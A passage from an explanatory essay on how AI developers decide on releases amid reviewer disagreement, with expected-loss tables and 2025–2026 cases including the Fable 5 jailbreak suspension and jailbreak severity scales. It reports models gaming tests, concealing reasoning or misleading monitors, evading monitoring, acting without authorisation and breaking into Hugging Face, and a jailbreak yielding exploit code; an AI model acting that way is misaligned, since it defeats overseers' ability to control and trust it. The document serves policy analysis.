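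4. An objection gets an entry even if it is outside the agreed scope or would take too long to fix.
5. Resolved entries stay in the record, with the version of the document in which the developer dealt with them.
6. If private information resolved an objection, the status says so.
7. If the details of an objection would help an attacker, the public entry describes it in general terms, and an outsider with access to the full version confirms that the description is fair.

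Developers may object that this is a lot of paperwork in the last weeks before a release. But OpenAI explained each of its three published refusals in three sentences or fewer. At that length, it could have answered all 22 recommendations in two or three pages.

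## Deciding on release while reviewers still disagree

A developer's leaders can understand every objection in a complete dissent record and still not know whether to release the model. They usually have to decide before the most important dispute is resolved, because the evidence that would settle it may take months to collect. They need a decision rule, and they should adopt it before the results come in. Every rule makes one kind of mistake more likely than another, so anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can pick one that gives the decision they want.

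### Five decision rules

The three reviewers in the pooling example put the chance that a release will lead to a serious attack within a year at 0.1, 1 and 20 per cent. Suppose the developer will accept a risk of up to 2 per cent.

| Rule | Verdict | Mistake it makes more likely | Who bears the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the pooled best estimate with the limit | Release at 1.3%, withhold at 7.0%, depending on the formula | Releasing a dangerous model because pooling hid the one reviewer who had seen the danger | The people attackers target |
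| Majority vote | Release, by 2 to 1 | The same, because a vote ignores how worried the minority is | The people attackers target, especially those with no seat on the panel |
| A veto for every reviewer | Withhold | Withholding a safe model | People the model would have helped, and the developer |
| Assume the danger is real unless reviewers can rule it out | Withhold, or add safeguards | Acting on a false alarm | Users with legitimate requests, and staff whose work has to wait |
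| Partial or staged release | Vetted partners first | Widening access because nothing has happened yet | People outside the first group, who wait for the benefits and then share the risk |

Giving every reviewer a veto stops more dangerous models than a majority vote does, but it also stops more safe ones. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of objecting to a dangerous model and a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a safe one, and they make their mistakes independently. If one objection is enough to stop a release, they will stop 97 per cent of dangerous models and 23 per cent of safe ones. If three must object, they will stop half of the dangerous models and about one safe model in a thousand. Real reviewers read the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller in practice.

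If any reviewer can veto a launch, the developer will look for panel members who are unlikely to do so. A reviewer with an unrelated grievance can also hold up the launch to win a concession. Both problems would shrink if the company's board could overrule a veto, provided it had to publish its reasons.

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the people who want to release the model carry the burden of proof. They can rarely meet it in full, because a test that finds nothing may just be weak. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the developer has to do next. Filtering certain virology questions would inconvenience some virologists, while withholding the release could keep a useful model from everyone for years.

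Staged release limits the damage from a mistake, but a developer can easily learn too little from the early stages. Suppose full access carries a 7 per cent chance of a serious attack in a year, and access for vetted partners carries a tenth of that risk. The chance of a serious attack during one month of partner access is then about 0.06 per cent, so the month will almost certainly pass without one even if the model is as dangerous as the most worried reviewers believe. The developer should therefore say beforehand what evidence from that month would justify wider access, such as the result of a fixed number of hours spent trying to break the safeguards.

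### Comparing expected losses

A developer can work out its limit from what it thinks is at stake. Give the release a benefit of 20 and a serious attack a cost of 1,000, in whatever unit the group prefers. (Both values are invented.) If the benefit comes whether or not there is an attack, the expected gain from releasing the model is

20 − 1,000 × p

where p is the probability of an attack. The gain is positive as long as p is below 20 / 1,000, or 2 per cent. If another group values the harm at 5,000, the limit falls to 20 / 5,000, or 0.4 per cent.

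The next table applies both values to the two pooled estimates. It also includes a release to vetted partners only, which is assumed to keep 8 of the 20 points of benefit and carry a tenth of the risk. Withholding the model scores zero.

| Value of the harm | Public release if p is 1.3% | Public release if p is 7.0% | Partners only, 1.3% | Partners only, 7.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +7 | −50 | +6.7 | +1 |
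| 5,000 | −45 | −330 | +1.5 | −27 |

When the harm is 1,000, the two pooled estimates lead to opposite decisions on public release, so the probability is worth arguing about. When the harm is 5,000, both lead to withholding the model, and the group doesn't have to settle how to pool the estimates. The people who chose 5,000 weighed the harm more heavily without misreading the evidence, perhaps because they run a hospital with no usable backups or think a sudden catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over decades.

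The partner columns help explain why people who disagree about a model's danger can often agree on a staged release. If the harm is 1,000, someone who believes the 1.3 per cent figure gives up only 0.3 points by starting with partners, and someone who believes the 7.0 per cent figure avoids an expected loss of 50. The compromise fails if the harm is 5,000 and the probability is 7.0 per cent, because the expected harm from even the partners' access then exceeds its expected benefit.

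The calculation adds gains and losses that fall on different people. If the company and its customers gain the 20 while patients in other countries risk losing the 1,000, a positive total doesn't show that the patients should accept the risk. They might reasonably ask for compensation, help with their defences, or a fixed limit on the probability of harm, however large the benefit.

### Inductive risk

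The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough. Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Most people would want far more evidence about the drug. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

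Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. The claim that a model is below High capability carries this risk. A reviewer who thinks a mistake could kill thousands of people will want more evidence for the claim than a colleague who expects a few extra fraud cases. Both can reason correctly from the same results and still reach different verdicts.

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that the problem begins long before the verdict. One of her examples is research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on several occasions and disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist has a reason to count a borderline slide as cancer if they mainly fear missing a carcinogen, and a reason not to if they mainly fear needless regulation.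 A policymaker who sees only the final count can't tell whether the pathologists tended to count borderline slides as cancer.

People who grade AI tests also have to decide how to count borderline cases. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and the graders find 44 answers clearly useful, 46 clearly useless and 10 borderline. If 50 useful answers would suggest danger, counting the borderline answers as useful puts the model above that threshold, at 54, while counting them as useless leaves it below, at 44.

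In her later book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may not replace evidence. By this standard, a reviewer may say that the tests provide too little evidence for a claim with such high stakes, but not that the model is safe because the company needs the revenue.

### Reporting probabilities and leaving the choice to others

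The best-known reply to Rudner is Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey thought that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and let other people act on them, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single decision to accept "this batch contains no live virus" could serve both purposes, but a probability could.

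This reply is very persuasive in a release review. A virologist has no special authority over how to weigh a hospital's losses against a software company's gains. If she reports 1.3 per cent, the group that values the harm at 1,000 and the group that values it at 5,000 can both use her figure, and everyone can see that they disagree about values.

Rudner had anticipated something like this objection. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is right. Jeffrey answered that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. He may be right, but a reviewer still has to decide when she has tested enough to report a probability, and it is sensible to test for longer when a mistake would be worse.

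Douglas's point about borderline evidence is harder to answer. The graders could report 44 clearly useful answers and 10 borderline ones, and let the decision-maker choose how to count the borderline ones. But a review involves hundreds of such choices, including how long to search for jailbreaks and which failed runs to discard, and no decision-maker could go through them all. Reviewers can list the few choices that would have changed the verdict if made differently. Reporting a probability with this list keeps most, but not all, value judgements out of the technical report.

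Developers also tend to ask for a category rather than a probability. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds that a model is below High, it accepts a hypothesis in Rudner's sense and has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Claude Opus 4 and precautionary safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It said the safeguards were precautionary and provisional, and that it applied them because it could no longer rule out this danger as clearly as it had for every earlier model.

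The rule worked well here because a false alarm would do fairly little harm. Anthropic tightened its security against theft of the weights and blocked a narrow range of requests related to weapons, but still released the model to customers. If Opus 4 was harmless, the precautions mainly made extra work for Anthropic's engineers and blocked some researchers' legitimate questions. Anthropic could also try out the safeguards before it was certain it needed them.

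Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in early 2026, when it relied on its staff survey to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. That conclusion may have been right, but Anthropic reached it by looking for evidence that would remove the doubt, whereas in the first case doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards. If the company had fixed a rule in advance, outsiders would have known which response to expect.

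### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI applied the same principle to a more disruptive decision. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The pause affected OpenAI's own researchers before any customer was involved.

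Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs remained paused while staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first. It said the stricter security had brought significant costs and delayed its research significantly, though the break-in at Hugging Face was also a reason for the stricter security.

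OpenAI's new monitoring procedure applies the same rule on a smaller scale. When the system reports a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A mistaken pause may waste some computing time, while a missed violation could mean another break-in, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

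On 1 September OpenAI said it believed Astra did meet the Critical level. If OpenAI had waited for that finding before acting, its staff would have worked for more than three weeks on a Critical model without the controls its policy requires.

OpenAI began to release Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company gave the full hacking capability, Astra's most dangerous skill, only to a small group of testers. The release was therefore limited by capability as well as by user. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra is also better at avoiding monitoring, which could make it harder to know what the model is doing. A filter on hacking requests doesn't help a reviewer who is worried about that, because people who ask for help with spreadsheets use the same underlying model.

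### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers voiced security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

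If GPT-6.1 Astra was safe enough after all, withholding it set customers back seven weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The delay hurt anyone who needed the better model in October. But OpenAI could end the delay whenever it chose, while it couldn't have undone whatever an overly persistent model did on customers' computers.

In Beaumont's report, Jain doesn't say how much unauthorised behaviour OpenAI would have accepted, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra later met the same standard or a lower one. They also can't tell whether the company's leaders compared an estimate with a limit or treated the researchers' objections as close to a veto.

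### Who makes the decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, describes its current procedure. A model goes through three stages: research, internal deployment (use by employees for practical work) and external deployment. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review, so approving a model for employees does not approve it for customers. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating the model and monitoring it. Once more people have access, it relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

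The account is less clear about who makes the final decision. OpenAI says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, but doesn't say which ones the group must see. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group's non-binding advice can range from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protections.

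The board committee comes closest to holding a veto. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. A committee that hears mainly from management may not know when to use that authority. Some of the staff who would have informed it have also changed jobs. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

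OpenAI's leaders are therefore free to use any of the five rules, or a different one for each model. This lets them respond to unforeseen facts, but it also makes their own incentives matter a great deal, and the company earns money from releases. Other developers leave similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published policies of twelve companies and found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

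### The staff disagreement of November 2026

On 24 November, a week after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios on a dispute inside both companies, citing more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the sources raised two main concerns. The first was that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so it can teach the model to cheat. The second was that the most advanced internal models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them.

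Some sources thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today describes a middle option of limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some employees feared executives would put profit before safety and had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

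IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the employees are unnamed, so readers can check very little of this. Two dozen people are also a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and those with the strongest worries are the most likely to talk to a reporter. The report is good evidence that the disagreement exists, but it gives little indication of how many people share each view.

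Employees may have good reasons to stay anonymous, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals in October, but others have said similar things under their own names. In September three Anthropic researchers went public with fears that AI could destroy humanity this decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). One of them, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for limiting the progress of the most powerful systems until they can be reliably controlled, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The dispute is therefore not simply between staff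 and management.

In replies to Axios, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic also said it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Neither company has announced a general halt. IBTimes UK notes that the report includes no response from executives to the specific charge about profit. California makes a similar charge, not yet tested in court, in a lawsuit against OpenAI. The suit alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro.

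Employees who use an unreleased model every day may notice problems weeks before an outside reviewer gets access. Before each release, a developer could privately ask all of them to estimate the risk and send the board committee the full distribution of estimates, with reasons. The committee would then know whether 24 employees were worried or 2,400, and staff would have less reason to go to the press.

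### The risk of a model that stays inside the company

In its reply to Axios, Anthropic also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Recent events support this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November account, reports that on 20 September a research model in training got limited internet access through a badly configured network service, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Employees can also connect an internally deployed model to the company's messages, code and infrastructure, which gives it more opportunity to do damage.

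Internal use is also growing. Business Standard reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged. The article also raises the concern that AI could speed up work on its successors and leave people less time to evaluate them. A developer that stops selling its best model but uses it to build the next one avoids misuse by customers but keeps much of the risk that worried its staff.

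In the expected-loss example, suppose internal use carries a 0.5 per cent chance of the same harm. Withholding the model then leaves an expected loss of 5 if the harm is valued at 1,000, or 25 if it is valued at 5,000. The comparison between releasing and withholding doesn't change, because the internal risk is the same either way. But for the group that values the harm at 5,000, the remaining loss exceeds the whole benefit of a public release. That group should also ask for limits on internal use and want to know what the company gains from it.

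Releasing a model adds customers, attackers and new ways for things to go wrong. A company would therefore be misusing Anthropic's point if it argued that a model that is dangerous even in internal use might as well be released. Internal use needs a separate decision, with its own reviewers and rule.

### Whether the limit should be a number

Nearly all of these decisions would be easier to judge if the developer had said in advance how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state this as a risk tolerance that combines a probability with a severity, such as "no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an event that kills 1,000 people". They scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria taken mostly from older high-risk industries. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving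 any condition an outsider could measure.

They give two reasons for stating a tolerance openly. A company without one still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine that level. A stated figure also makes it obvious if the company later relaxes its standard. They also want the tolerance to determine pairs of more practical thresholds, so that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, its safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness or the company pauses. They acknowledge that their scores involve judgement, and the scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do.

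The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with such a figure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so fast. A developer that announced a risk of 0.7 per cent against a limit of 1 per cent would be claiming more precision than it has. Its staff would also know how low the estimate had to be to allow release. In the earlier misuse example, lowering the assumed chance of safeguard failure from 50 to 10 per cent alone cut the estimate by a factor of five, and a team under pressure could probably find arguments for the lower figure.

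The space shuttle is an example of this danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' number gave a false impression of safety, but because both groups had given numbers, Feynman could see that they differed by a factor of 1,000. He could not have seen this if both groups had called the risk "acceptable".

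The objection is also weaker against the limit than against the estimate. People can decide what limit they are willing to accept without knowing how dangerous any model is. A company that refuses to set a limit still applies one implicitly when it releases a model. If it releases a model with a benefit of 20 when its reviewers' pooled estimate is 7.0 per cent, it is treating the harm as less than about 286 (20 divided by 0.07). The people who might suffer the harm are entitled to see that figure and dispute it.

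*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies set numerical limits on risk and use them to choose capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions until risk estimates improve. A developer would then have to explain why a model below its capability threshold is likely to stay within the risk limit. Reviewers could challenge that explanation without claiming to know the risk precisely.

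A numerical limit also needs a rule for when reviewers' estimates fall on both sides of it, which will be common. For a hosted model, a developer might commit to something like this: "We will release the model to the public only if the arithmetic mean of the reviewers' estimates is below 2 per cent a year. If any reviewer's estimate is above 10 per cent, the board must also answer that reviewer in writing before the release. If the mean is between 2 and 10 per cent, only vetted partners get access, and only if the board finds that limiting access to them keeps the risk below 2 per cent a year. If the mean is above 10 per cent, nobody outside the company gets access, and the board decides whether employees may go on using the model." The three reviewers' mean of 7.0 per cent would rule out a public release, and the board would have to consider the partners' access separately. Someone who thinks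 2 per cent is far too high could say so before the developer has a finished model to sell.

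## Checking the decision after release

Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if the risk of a serious attack is below 2 per cent a year, and a year then passes without one. This is weak evidence that the developer's leaders were right to release the model, because even if the risk was really 20 per cent, there was an 80 per cent chance of a year without an attack.

### Why a quiet year proves little

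If one reviewer puts the chance of a serious attack within a year at 1 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent, their estimates imply a 99 and an 80 per cent chance of no such attack. A year without one therefore favours the first estimate by only 99 to 80. If both estimates were equally credible at the start and the risk stayed constant, it would take 11 such years in a row to make the first ten times as credible as the second, and developers replace their models long before that.

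Harm can also go undetected. Someone who breaks into a company with a model's help has no reason to say so, and the victim may never learn what tools the attacker used. If investigators trace only half of the attacks to the model, the 11 years become 23.

If no harm follows a release, caution may also be the reason. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair their software. If no wave of attacks follows, Anthropic can credit the restriction, and its critics can say there was never much danger. Both sides expected no wave of attacks, so the absence of one can't show which side was right.

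An actual attack would be stronger evidence, but even that might not settle whether the release decision was right, because the attacker might have done just as well with another model.

Reviewers can learn more by checking the assumptions behind their estimates. Within weeks they can find out whether the safeguards have held, whether an equally capable model has become available elsewhere, and how many legitimate requests the safeguards block. These checks can show that someone's estimate rested on a false assumption, though they don't reveal the probability of a catastrophe.

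### GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version. The full model could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, it shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University tested how credible readers found the model's text, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. Groups at the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Oregon studied the model's biases and ways to detect its text.

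Cornell's readers gave text from the full GPT-2 model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. This was an early use of marginal risk, with the company's previous release as the baseline. The Middlebury researchers found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company thought this was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

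In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The report could cover only the smaller versions, because OpenAI was just then releasing the largest one to the public.

Critics had objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding, built with the same general method. A similar model was therefore already available for the last three months of the staged release.

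The absence of known misuse didn't settle the argument, because supporters could say that the delay had given researchers time to work on detection, and critics could say that the fears had been exaggerated. The staged release did produce useful measurements, such as the credibility scores and the detection rate. But OpenAI had not said in February what scores would lead it to stop, so nobody could tell whether the results had passed a test or OpenAI had found reasons for a decision it already favoured.

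### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government reopened a release decision three days after the release. Anthropic had launched two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable in any model.

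Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of Amazon's report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

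On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the government was mainly concerned about who the users were, because Anthropic had vetted the organisations that used Mythos 5.

### What the government and Anthropic said

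Anthropic said at the time that the directive cited national security without giving specific details, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments by the company. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests.

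The government may have concluded that the jailbreak was minor, that Anthropic had fixed it, or that the commitments mattered more than how serious the jailbreak was or whether it was fixed. Lutnick's explanation fits all three, so the end of the suspension doesn't show whether the suspension was justified.

There is a reasonable case for acting first and investigating afterwards, because in the first hours nobody could be sure how much the jailbreak unlocked, and a developer can switch a hosted model back on. But the government gave no public standard for judging its decision, and its relations with Anthropic were already bad. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), a commentary by a British law firm, recounts that the defence secretary had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow two military and surveillance uses of its models. A federal judge found that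 the government's measures in that dispute appeared designed to punish Anthropic. This history is a good reason to want the technical grounds for the June directive in writing. It doesn't prove that the directive was retaliation, and DW reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. This is a strong objection to a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall, because if every model has narrow jailbreaks, such a rule can't separate dangerous models from safe ones. This particular jailbreak could still have been harmful.

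Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with less capable models, and many of them found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and published few details about its method.

If Anthropic's results are right, that one demonstration gave an attacker almost nothing new. But a task easy enough for weaker models can't show how much ability a jailbreak unlocks. A better test would use tasks that Mythos 5 can do and other available models can't. Since Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, its score on those tasks after the jailbreak would show how much of the protected ability had become available. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models, but it has not published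 figures from such a test.

The same test would help with a complaint from Mishcon de Reya, which finds it hard to reconcile Anthropic's warnings about how dangerous its models are with the company's claim that the jailbreak added nothing to what public models can do. Both statements can be true if the jailbreak gave access only to abilities that weaker models share, but they conflict if it also gave access to abilities those models lack.

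Amazon's view of the outcome is less clear. Anthropic says Amazon helped review the evidence and that the two companies are now working on a common way to rate jailbreaks, but Amazon could do both without agreeing that its finding was minor.

### The cost of the new safeguard

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also says researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and it includes none of CAISI's test results.

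The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. When it flags a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8. As a safety margin, Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and some users had complained that they blocked too much.

Anthropic didn't say how many more requests the new classifier wrongly flags, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix is worth the extra mistakes. As a hypothetical example, if programmers send the model ten million requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one more in every 200, it makes 50,000 extra mistakes a day. The technique it stops, by Anthropic's account, gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model. If the rate is instead one in 200,000, there are only 50 extra mistakes a day and hardly anyone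 will notice.

The fix may have been worth its drawbacks anyway, since it helped bring the model back. But it was partly a response to political pressure, and safeguards added under pressure are hard to remove because nobody wants to be responsible for loosening one just before an attack.

### What outside researchers found

The technology site Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, provided systematic evidence in late July. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on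 more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI's results support Anthropic's claim that Fable's safeguards were unusually strong. They are weaker evidence about the June dispute, because FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks and Amazon's jailbreak was apparently narrow. FAR.AI also published its results four weeks after Fable's return, so they may reflect the improved safeguards.

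FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, meaning a model can meet it and still be insecure. For example, FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one has made the model help with cyberattacks. A reviewer who reads "no universal jailbreaks found" should therefore ask how hard people looked and what methods they used.

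The comparison also helps in judging whether suspending one model does much good. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the ecosystem's security depends greatly on its weakest accessible models. Suspending Fable 5 would therefore reduce the danger only if the model could do something harmful that less protected models couldn't. Whether it could was also the unresolved question about Amazon's jailbreak.

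### A scale for rating jailbreaks

After the suspension Anthropic said that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Developers therefore couldn't tell which findings to fix first, and governments couldn't tell when to intervene. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft a scale based on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
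- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack or target the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

In July Anthropic published a more detailed draft with five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. For any other jailbreak, the rater adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which people may raise but never lower. They might raise it if, for example, there is no quick fix or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another one.

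The ban on lowering a level stops a developer from downgrading an embarrassing result at the last moment. But a developer that wants a low rating can still get one by scoring the capability gain as zero earlier in the process.

A rating can also change while the model stays the same. In the draft's example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. Finding it would have been a large capability gain then, but the gain is zero now that every security scanner detects it. Measuring the gain against current tools makes sense when deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak. As with marginal risk, though, only a fixed baseline would show the total change over the years.

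In November, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association to which Anthropic belongs, released a similar scheme called the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. It renames some of the criteria and scores each of the four from 0 to 3. The first two scores measure severity, and the other two measure how likely attackers are to use the jailbreak. As of December 2026, the framework is still a proposal. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is inviting comments until 21 December and will test the framework on different jailbreaks. The Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

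### One finding and two raters

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that makes a model find a flaw in a small program and write a working attack. Weaker public models can do the same. The researcher has not tried the jailbreak on harder tasks. Two raters accept all these facts and score the finding with the Forum's criteria.

| Criterion | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means | First rater | Second rater |
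|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards | 0 | 2 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | Works for unrelated kinds of attack | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs expert guidance throughout | A novice can run it with little effort | 3 | 3 |
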